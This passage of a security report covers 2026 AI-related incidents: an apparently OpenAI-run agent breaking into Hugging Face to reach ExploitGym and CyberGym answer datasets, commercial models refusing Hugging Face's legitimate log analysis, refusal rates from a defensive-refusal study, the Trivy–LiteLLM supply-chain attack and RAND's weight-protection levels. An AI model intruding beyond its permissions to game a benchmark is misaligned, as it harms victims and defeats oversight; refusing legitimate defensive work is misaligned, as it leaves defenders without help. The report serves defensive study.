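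The last control is fast alerting. Several of the company's security tools detected parts of the attack, but noze reports that nobody gave the alerts a high enough priority at the time. Much of the spread happened over a weekend, and the intrusion ended on Monday after the security team cut network access. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. Elastic suggests alerting whenever a data worker starts a command shell or a download tool, which ordinary data processing rarely requires.

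None of these standard controls is specific to AI, so the case supports Sherman's argument that existing security practice covers most threats to AI data. It also suggests that organizations often don't apply that practice to the machines that prepare data. Jacob Krell, a security director quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, says these pipelines get almost no security scrutiny because teams regard them as plumbing.

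### What the intruder reached and what it left alone

The agent gained broad access but took fairly little. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reprints a summary of the timeline, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agent accessed. The datasets' names and files suggest that they hold solutions to two tests of hacking ability, ExploitGym and CyberGym. OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, and Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to get the answers. The only customer records the agent read were operational data about searches on the dataset service.

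Hugging Face found no other customer-facing models, datasets, apps or packages affected. According to noze, the agent read an internal database without changing it, and network records rule out bulk copying. It also gained permission to change source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes, and the published software matched its expected hashes. An altered package could have spread the intrusion to everyone who installed it, as happened with LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models.

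This is the victim's account, and noze points out that no outside investigator has confirmed it, though an outsider with access could check specific claims such as the matching hashes. The modest losses reflect the agent's aim more than the strength of the defences. A thief with the same access and an interest in customers' private models could have done far more harm.

### Using AI to read the logs

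Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and credits that system with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. The company then ran AI agents over the log of thousands of automated actions to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The list of credentials mattered most, because the company had to replace every credential the agent had seen. The agent had compressed and scrambled much of its traffic, so according to noze a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the credentials that investigators found after decoding it. Replacing only that quarter would have left the intruder with working credentials.

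Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models hosted by their developers, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. noze names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Refusals did not hinder the attacking models in the same way, because OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks for its test.

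Models refused legitimate defenders before this, too. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams sent to language models while defending live systems against professional attackers in an American competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 per cent of them, counting evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8 per cent for requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3 per cent for requests about analysing malicious software.

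The models refused none of the students' requests for log analysis, the task Hugging Face needed done. The content of the logs probably explains the difference, because Hugging Face's were full of working attack code. Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models.

Models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent, so the statement itself seems to have caused some of the refusals. Models have some reason to distrust it, because attackers make the same claim. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* notes that in recent breaches attackers had convinced models that they were doing defensive work.

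A model cannot check a user's identity from the conversation, so the developer has to do it beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give approved organisations access to their most capable models for security work, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the breach. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by CNA, prefers such controlled access to removing the safeguards. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

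Bianco (2026) goes further in *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, and argues that defenders need the final say over what their AI will do. This means having either a model that does not refuse security work or a fallback for when their model refuses. He advises security teams to record how often their models refuse. This takes little effort, and a team can start by giving its usual model the logs of an old attack.

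Hugging Face recommends that organisations vet a capable model and have it ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Approved access to a hosted model is easier to arrange, but it still requires sending logs, and any credentials in them, to another company. Bianco acknowledges that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting such models is its business, and that most organisations could not. A national cybersecurity agency could run a model for hospitals and small companies, but they would have to trust the agency with their logs.

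## Compromised software, model files and data suppliers

The intruder at Hugging Face gained permission to alter the company's software but did not change it. Four months earlier, a criminal group called TeamPCP had used similar access to plant malicious code in software that thousands of organisations run. The group attacked through the software supply chain, which consists of the outside packages, tools and services that an organisation's own software depends on. The attack spread from a security scanner to LiteLLM and then to Mercor, a company that supplies training data to several leading AI developers.

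### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The scanner was Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. Many organisations run it automatically whenever they build a program. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers took a privileged access token from Trivy's build system in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attackers still had access. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company SOCRadar, attributes the February theft to an autonomous agent and the later attack to TeamPCP.

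On 19 March, TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy on the code-sharing site GitHub. A tag is a label that points to one copy of the code, and whoever controls the project can move it. Organisations that requested an older version therefore received malicious code, which copied their credentials and then ran the real scan, so they saw the results they expected.

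LiteLLM's makers ran Trivy in their own build system. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, name three causes of the compromise that followed. The system did not require a particular version of Trivy, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. If the scan had run separately from the publishing step, the malicious scanner would have had no publishing credential to steal. Aqua published a warning on 20 March, so there were also four days to replace the credential.

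At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, appeared on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages. Another, 1.82.8, followed 13 minutes later. The malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. In version 1.82.7, it ran when a program loaded LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code ran even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM. Some victims never chose to install LiteLLM, because several frameworks for building AI agents install it automatically.

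LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports an exposure of about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts over 119,000 downloads of the two compromised versions. The longer figure fits the download count better, because PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 68,000 in 40 minutes.

Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its makers had pinned the dependencies, fixing the exact version of each package. PyPI recommends pinning with a lock file, which also records each package's hash, and setting a cooldown, which refuses packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both LiteLLM releases.

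A cooldown would not have stopped the redirected Trivy tags, because TeamPCP copied the original dates onto its forged code. Aqua recommends pinning such add-ons to the hash of their code, which nobody can redirect. Cooldowns also rely on someone else finding the malware first. SOCRadar reports that engineers discovered the LiteLLM attack because a bug in the malware crashed their machines. If every company had waited three days, discovery would have depended on the researchers who scan new packages.

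### How far the stolen credentials spread

In August, the security company CloudSEK (2026) listed more than 2,500 organisations that the campaign may have exposed, and put the number of build pipelines at 434,000. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the 434,000 are files the attackers collected, not pipelines. CloudSEK obtained the files from confidential sources. An organisation's presence on the list suggests that a file came from its system, but does not show that anyone used a credential in the file.

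Other companies then analysed the same data. Kurmi (2026), in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, describes all the secrets as stolen, while CloudSEK calls them "potentially exposed". The files come from the attackers, so it is reasonable to say the secrets were stolen, but it is less certain which organisations they belong to. SOCRadar rates the match to an organisation as high confidence in only 56 per cent of 2,188 records.

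Most of the exposure came from the scanner, although headlines attributed it to LiteLLM. In SOCRadar's analysis, 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations had lost files before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. LiteLLM alone could therefore have exposed at most 103 of them. That is few compared with the 119,000 downloads, so the list may miss many of LiteLLM's victims.

A few victims have been identified with more confidence. Checkmarx, another security company, said that attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its code repositories and publish malicious software. CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that the Trivy attack led to the theft of about 91.7 GB of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably keep using the stolen credentials long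 after the attack. Removing the malicious packages did not prevent this, because a stolen credential works until its owner replaces it.

### Mercor and its customers

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. On 31 March, it became the first organisation to confirm publicly that the campaign had led to a breach, according to Hartman (2026) in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*.

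Mercor said that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM, that it had acted to contain the incident, and that outside investigators were at work. It did not confirm what the intruders took.

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. Hartman breaks this total down into 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. Lapsus$ published samples, including what looked like internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group had some real data but do not show that it had all 4 terabytes. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claims.

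Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor calls the claims speculative.

AI developers were worried instead about their training methods. To produce useful training data, Mercor's experts need to know what a developer wants its model to learn and how to judge a good answer. The Next Web (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed how developers select and label data and plan their training, but nobody has confirmed this. If the report is right, a thief could learn part of the know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND call algorithmic insights.

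When several developers hire the same supplier, one breach can expose them all, because the supplier may hold instructions from each of them. A developer's own defences do not protect information held by the supplier. An extortion group that would probably rank no higher than OC3 on RAND's scale may have obtained information that developers try to protect from states. Shared software creates the same problem. For example, one stolen publishing credential at LiteLLM exposed everyone who installed the next version.

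A developer can reduce the damage from a breach by splitting work among suppliers, leaving product names out of instructions and requiring separate storage for each customer. It cannot withhold the instructions, because the experts need them. Customers can also stop working with a supplier. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated without pausing. But the breach does not seem to have deterred investors, since by July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

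### Model files that run code

Many organisations start from a model that someone else trained, and the file it comes in can be as dangerous as a malicious package. One common method of saving a model to a file (serialisation) uses pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these instructions can call almost any function on the computer.

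Suppose the company with the bird app downloads a free image model saved this way, and an attacker has added an instruction to the file that copies the company's cloud credentials. The instruction runs when the program opens the file, before the model processes any images. The model may still identify birds perfectly, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the theft.

Weights-only formats avoid this. A file in Safetensors, a popular one, contains a short description of the tables of numbers, followed by the numbers. Other formats also store the model's architecture, as a fixed set of mathematical operations. Some loading programs can be set to accept only weights from a pickle file. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published with agencies from other countries, recommends these methods wherever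 possible and says that they rarely have significant downsides.

A safe format protects only the step of loading the weights. Some models come with their own Python code for preparing inputs, and that code can do anything. An attacker can also hide pieces of malware in the weights, which antivirus software may not scan, although another program must then reassemble and run them. Loading programs also have vulnerabilities, such as the file-reading flaws in Keras. A backdoor learned in training consists of ordinary weights, so any format can store it.

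Scanners check model files for dangerous instructions before anyone opens them. A scanner that searches for known dangerous functions misses attacks that use other functions. One that allows only known harmless functions is stricter, but it rejects some legitimate models. The agencies cite 2025 research in which malicious model files still got past the security checks of popular sharing platforms, and they warn that it is hard to verify how well such tools work.

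A scanner also has to read whatever it checks, so an attacker who controls it can read the same things. Trivy scans ordinary software, but the same risk applies to model scanners. A scanner is safest on an isolated machine with no credentials.

### Signing a model, step by step

Developers can sign models much as publishers sign lists of dataset hashes. It works like this:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and any code, and puts the hashes in a single list.
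2. The developer signs the list with a secret key and publishes the list and signature with the model. Signing the whole list stops an attacker from removing a file or swapping in an old one.
3. The customer gets the matching public key from somewhere other than the download page. Otherwise an attacker who took over the page could replace the key along with the model.
4. The customer's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and refuses to load the model if anything differs. It repeats the check when the model moves to another machine.

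If the customer fine-tunes the model, the weights change and the developer's signature no longer matches. The customer then has to sign the new version.

After the attack, LiteLLM's makers began signing their container images. They advise users to fetch the public key from a fixed copy of the code, identified by its hash rather than a version tag. Tags can be moved to different code, as TeamPCP did with nearly every tag in the Trivy attack.

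Like hashes, signatures help only if someone checks them. Aqua found that GitHub had signed the original Trivy code but not the forged code, which the affected build systems ran anyway. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious versions, but the badge means only that nobody can change a release later, not that the release is safe.

Aqua reports that the attackers also tried to collect signing keys. Developers should therefore keep these keys away from the build system, or use short-lived credentials, which PyPI recommends through a service called Trusted Publishers. The service also gives users a signed record of the system that published each release.

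That record would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM versions, because the attackers uploaded them outside the project's normal release process. It would not have exposed the malicious Trivy version, because the attackers triggered the project's own release system, so the record of where the release came from would have been accurate.

A valid signature does not show that a file is harmless, because a developer can unknowingly sign a backdoored model.

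### A bill of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also covers the models and data. The table below shows what the bird company might record.

| Component | What the company records | News that would send someone to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Publisher, version and hash | Researchers find a backdoor in that version |
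| Photographs | Source and date of each batch | Vandals replaced pictures on one of the sites |
| Labels | The outside firm that named the birds | Intruders broke into that firm |
| Software packages | Exact version of each, including those that other packages installed | Someone published a malicious version |
| Build tools | The scanner and version used for each release | Attackers took over the scanner |

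A program can fill in the software rows automatically at each build, while people usually have to record where the model, photographs and labels came from. The company then signs the list and gives it to customers, such as a museum that uses the app. The museum stores it with the lists for its other products. When news of a malicious package breaks, the museum can search the lists for the package and version and learn within minutes which products to disconnect. LiteLLM published scripts that search old build logs for the two malicious versions, which is a slower way to find affected products.

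The last row of the table is easy to leave out because a bill of materials usually covers what is in the finished product, which does not include scanners. An organisation with a complete bill of materials could have checked for LiteLLM immediately and still missed the scanner Trivy, which accounts for most of the exposure in CloudSEK's data.

A bill of materials may be incomplete because a supplier does not know, or prefers not to say, where its own supplier got a dataset. An accurate entry can also be too broad to help. For example, "Common Crawl, 2025" does not identify which of several billion pages somebody poisoned. A bill that correctly lists LiteLLM 1.82.8, which steals passwords, is useful as a warning only after someone discovers that the package is malicious.

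### The 2026 joint guidance

Australia published the guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with the NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. New Zealand released the revised version on 6 March, 13 days before the attack through Trivy. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for organisations that build or buy AI systems.

The agencies divide the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and outside services. For most risks, they suggest a question for buyers to ask suppliers, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" Buyers without AI specialists can ask these questions but may struggle to judge the answers.

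The Australian government's summary of the revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new advice on testing models' performance and on quarantining outside data, which means storing the data on isolated machines and scanning it before moving it to internal systems. Quarantining is good advice in light of the intrusion at Hugging Face four months later, which began with uploaded datasets.

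The advice on software would have helped less against TeamPCP. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend giving software the fewest permissions it needs, which would have kept LiteLLM's publishing credential away from the scanner. They also recommend checksums and signatures to detect tampering during download, but the malicious LiteLLM versions were not altered in transit, so their checksums would have matched those on PyPI. The software section does not mention pinned versions or cooldowns, the measures that would have protected LiteLLM's users most directly.

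For outside services, the agencies suggest separate cloud storage and contracts that give the customer audit rights, limit how the supplier uses the customer's data and assign responsibility for each protection. These contract terms suit a supplier like Mercor, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get them. The agencies also tell organisations to require AI bills of materials from suppliers, while acknowledging that such documents are still emerging, so some suppliers will not yet know how to produce them. EU product-security law will add pressure by requiring software bills of materials for many products.

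Few figures show how many organisations follow such practices. The agencies cite surveys about AI data leaks but give no figures for model signing or bills of materials. Kurmi asserts that most enterprises have no security controls on their build systems, but gives no data and works for a company that sells such controls.

The best measurement comes from PyPI, which estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations during the attack were unpinned and fetched the newest version. The estimate covers one package on one morning. It also counts installations rather than organisations, and a single automated system can install the same package hundreds of times a day, so the share of organisations that pin their software could be much higher or lower than this estimate suggests.

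## Theft of model weights and research secrets

The intruders at Mercor may have learned some developers' training methods second-hand. The model weights and the know-how for building better models that developers hold themselves are more valuable. Thieves use many of the same methods to reach both, but the defences differ. Weights are a few very large files, so a company can keep them in a few places and monitor how much data leaves. Know-how is scattered across code, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give it away in a conversation.

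### RAND's five levels of protection for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defined the five grades of attacker used to describe this problem. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors, each a single technique that could bring a thief closer to the weights. They range from exploiting an unpatched software flaw to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. Some cost little, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. RAND judged that only states could carry out eight of the 38.

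Many of these routes work independently. A company can encrypt its weights properly and still lose them if a researcher leaves a temporary copy on a test server, and spending more on encryption will not prevent such a leak.

RAND then grouped the defences into the five security levels that match those grades. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Main additions |
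|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access limits and logs for the weights, basic encryption, two-step login, software updates within about a month |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys for login; testing by an outside firm; responders on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No direct copying of the weights, even by most authorised staff; two people to approve changes to sensitive code; staff screening; suppliers as secure as the company itself |
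| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Weights on physically separate machines; a limit on outgoing data built into the hardware; confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; software and hardware only from the company itself or extremely reliable sources |

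SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, engineers can experiment on a model by sending code to a machine that holds the weights and getting back a limited amount of output. RAND's benchmark allows 100 people to do this. Another 50 at most may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some experts wanted to cut access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

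RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, each strong enough to stop an attack if all the others fail. It calls for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of flaws in widely used software that nobody else has found.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. A model that serves customers needs a connection to the outside world, and no product on the market could defend such a system against a determined, capable state. RAND recommended developing special hardware to hold the weights and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community.

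The levels rest on expert judgement, since RAND did not test whether a company that meets a level can withstand the matching attacker. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the higher levels ranged from SL3 being enough to stop everyone to no system being able to seriously hinder the strongest states. The levels are useful for comparing companies' defences, but meeting SL4 does not guarantee that a company can withstand an attack by a state.

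### Limiting how much data can leave

Model weights are large, so exfiltrating them (copying them out of a system without permission) is slow. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposed using their size as a defense. If a company caps the total amount of data that can leave its servers, even a thief who controls those servers may be unable to get the weights out.

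Copying a 1-terabyte model over a connection that carries 1 megabyte per second takes about 12 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes just over three years, and by then the model will probably be out of date.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a model can still perform decently with 4 bits stored per weight, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Researchers have also shown that a thief who accepts difficult decompression could compress weights 16 to 100 times. The table shows how this changes the calculation, assuming that the original model uses 16 bits per weight.

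| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1,000 GB | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| A 4-bit version | 250 GB | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 62.5 GB | 17 hours | 10 weeks |
| The whole model, compressed 100 times | 10 GB | 3 hours | 12 days |

RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are when setting a limit. One of its examples for SL4 is a cap of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, which is 50 gigabytes for this model. At that rate, the whole file would take 20 years to leave, but the 10-gigabyte version would take about ten weeks. Assuming the weights are ten times smaller lowers the cap to 5 gigabytes a year, so the 10-gigabyte version would take two years.

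Customer traffic is a bigger obstacle, because a company cannot set the limit on outgoing data below the amount it sends to customers. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a leading model. A limit high enough for this traffic would delay a thief by only about a day, while a limit of 10 kilobytes per second would allow less than a thousandth of the traffic.

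A thief who used the whole allowance would be noticed, because customers would stop getting answers. To avoid detection, the thief could use only the spare capacity that the company keeps for busy periods. Rinberg and colleagues therefore see the limit as a way to give monitoring and response teams time to act.

They also suggest compressing the text before it leaves, which would allow a tighter limit. A language model can predict much of a text, so a system with the same model at both ends needs to send only enough information to correct the predictions. In tests on real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to about 9 per cent of its original size. A company with 1 terabyte of daily text could then lower its limit to 90 gigabytes, and stealing the full model would take 11 days instead of one. But stealing the 62.5-gigabyte version in the table would still take less than a day.

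In a more extreme method, a small model outside the protected servers sends ten yes-or-no questions to the large one. This cuts the outgoing data by more than 99.5 per cent, but it closed only 7 to 72 per cent of the performance gap between the two models, depending on the test. Rinberg and colleagues do not consider the method ready for use.

Traffic limits also don't stop thieves who avoid the monitored connection. They could carry off a drive or find a less protected copy of the weights elsewhere. They could also measure a machine's power use or radio emissions, a method that is probably too slow for stealing the weights but could capture an encryption key because it is so small.

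The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over whether output limits are extremely useful and easy to live with, or ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Their usefulness seems to depend on what a machine is for. RAND's example for research machines gives each of 50 approved people 1 gigabyte of output a month. All 50 would have to conspire for 20 months to copy the 1-terabyte model, or for about five weeks to copy the 62.5-gigabyte version. Machines that serve millions of customers cannot have a limit nearly that tight.

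### Copying a model through its answers

Customers can copy a model without access to its weights. A rival of the bird company could send 100,000 photographs to the company's API, save the names it returns, and use them as labels to train its own model. This is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The rival's model will not be identical to the original and will pick up some of its mistakes, but it may be good enough to sell. To copy a language model, a rival would collect answers to questions instead of names of birds.

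RAND also describes model extraction, in which an attacker tries to calculate the actual weights from the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one part of several OpenAI models this way using ordinary customer access. The experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because a rival can train its own model on the answers the company sells, and limits on outgoing traffic have to let those answers through. At SL3, RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can use the model and looking for unusual numbers or types of questions. When the system detects an attempt at distillation, it should refuse to answer or suspend the account. A rival can spread its questions over many false accounts so that none stands out, so RAND also recommends looking for patterns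 across all users. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but a company can't rule it out while it sells access to the model.

### Protecting know-how

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights. They list 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include drawing secrets out of people in conversation, learning them from former employees and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. These methods are little use for stealing a terabyte of weights, but they can reveal an idea that takes a few sentences to explain. Participants in the study pointed out that even the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

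Twenty experts rated how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker. They considered several feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed credentials, exploiting set-up errors, tricking employees, obtaining leaks from former staff and compromising software packages. These methods mostly rely on the defender's mistakes, so they require little skill. Two of these methods contributed to the attacks earlier in 2026, when a set-up error gave the intruder at Hugging Face administrator rights and TeamPCP spread malicious code through trusted packages.

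The experts were most worried about human sources, such as employees who take bribes or talk too freely at conferences. Their backgrounds may have influenced this, since three specialised in attacks that use human sources and only one in AI research. The group was well qualified to judge how secrets leak, but less qualified to judge how much the remedies would slow research.

The main remedy is to divide secrets into compartments so that each person knows only what their job requires. Suppose a new training method combines a way of filtering data, a change to the model's architecture and a training schedule. If a different team holds each part, a thief who bribes a member of one team gets only that team's part.

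The five levels for know-how build on those for weights. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypted laptops, proper exit procedures and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 formalises this restricted sharing with code names and separate confidentiality agreements. It also bans personal devices for research, restricts screenshots, and uses software to flag unusual staff behaviour. Defence contractors already work this way, but it would be a noticeable change for AI researchers.

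At level 4, staff must report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and they cannot use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. At level 5, nobody works remotely, some staff may have to live on site, and no one can belong to more than one of the most secret compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this last rule is particularly difficult in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

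The experts also disagreed about whether these levels are worthwhile. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproofed or radio-shielded rooms, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. Both groups are probably right about the attacks they know best, because states use microphones and radio equipment far more than criminals do.

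An older case shows how an insider might get around a company's controls on copying. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. Prosecutors alleged that he pasted the material into a note-taking app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files over about a year, while working for two Chinese start-ups, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. An investigator at Google confronted him in December 2023, when most of the copying was presumably over.

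### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He first appeared in court on 13 October.

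Prosecutors say that security cameras recorded the engineer near the room nearly a dozen times in September, and that security staff found a similar device in a bag with his identification. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* reports that he allegedly used a chatbot account in his spouse's name to learn how to build and hide a recorder. Over about a month, he also allegedly asked an AI productivity agent about meeting rooms and calendars, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. If he did, the case resembles a risk that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, in which a company's AI tools give employees information they don't need to see.

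OpenAI said the device was sophisticated, used encryption and was designed to evade detection. The FBI identified the hardware as a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $14. Both descriptions can be accurate, since software can add the encryption, but at that price almost any employee could afford to bug a room.

OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. However, a microphone in a conference room would mainly pick up know-how, and OpenAI did not say in that statement whether the device had recorded any meetings. It is also unclear whether the engineer, if guilty, acted alone or for a company or state.

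A specialist team found the device in a physical search about two days after someone installed it, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). The conference room had no security camera when the device was installed, which made the search more important. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes such searches about once a month.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

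The second October case involved Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting initiative that sells cybersecurity services to the government. Cathedral took part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software without success. They then set AI agents to work on the business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

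Cathedral says its agents reached meeting transcripts, information about salaries and job offers, and internal Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a *Washington Post* report.

Anthropic confirms Cathedral got into a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

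Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the breach's implications for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both companies had commercial reasons for their versions, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He said Anthropic could have done better, but that connections to outside software are a problem for the whole industry.

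Anthropic's defences protected its model weights but did less well at protecting its know-how, which is typically found in internal messages about advanced models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some companies to protect their weights better than their insights, and the breach shows what an attacker can reach in such a company.

### What developers disclose about their own defences

OpenAI said after the arrest that its security programme protects against threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states". These threats range from OC3 to OC5 on RAND's scale. The statement did not include a security level or test results for the defences.

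Anthropic has adopted upload limits to protect its weights, according to Rinberg. RAND includes such limits at SL3 and SL4, but they do not by themselves place a company at either level, because each level also requires all the measures of the levels below it. Cathedral's route through outside software suggests a possible gap at SL3, which requires every supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself.

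RAND noted in 2024 that developers' voluntary safety policies often specified which attackers a model needed protection from, but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who did not inspect any companies, think leading developers may already follow most of the level 1 and 2 practices for protecting know-how. Developers have good reasons to keep the details of their defences private, but they could publish the security level they aim for and whether an outside team agrees they have reached it.

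### Whether strict secrecy is worth the cost

Strict secrecy slows research and can discourage staff from speaking up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who favoured strong measures generally accepted that these were expensive. Experts disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the measures.

Rules protecting research secrets can affect debate inside a company, as when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. OpenAI said that they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). The researchers dispute the circumstances and worry that employees will find it harder to discuss AI safety. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, partly because the information at issue is secret. RAND's framework for know-how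 includes whistleblower protection from level 2 upward, but staff at a company with such a policy can still be unsure what they are allowed to say.

Secrecy may also achieve little if other companies soon release models that are just as good. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, now catch up with the leading closed models within months, and a thief then gains little by stealing the closed models' weights. Know-how can lose its value even faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks before others discover them or find something better.

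The Chinese company DeepSeek built models that competed with leading American ones on several tests while using about a tenth of the computing power for training, partly through its own improvements in method. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because its published training cost leaves out earlier research and experiments, but it shows that a rival can catch up without stealing weights.

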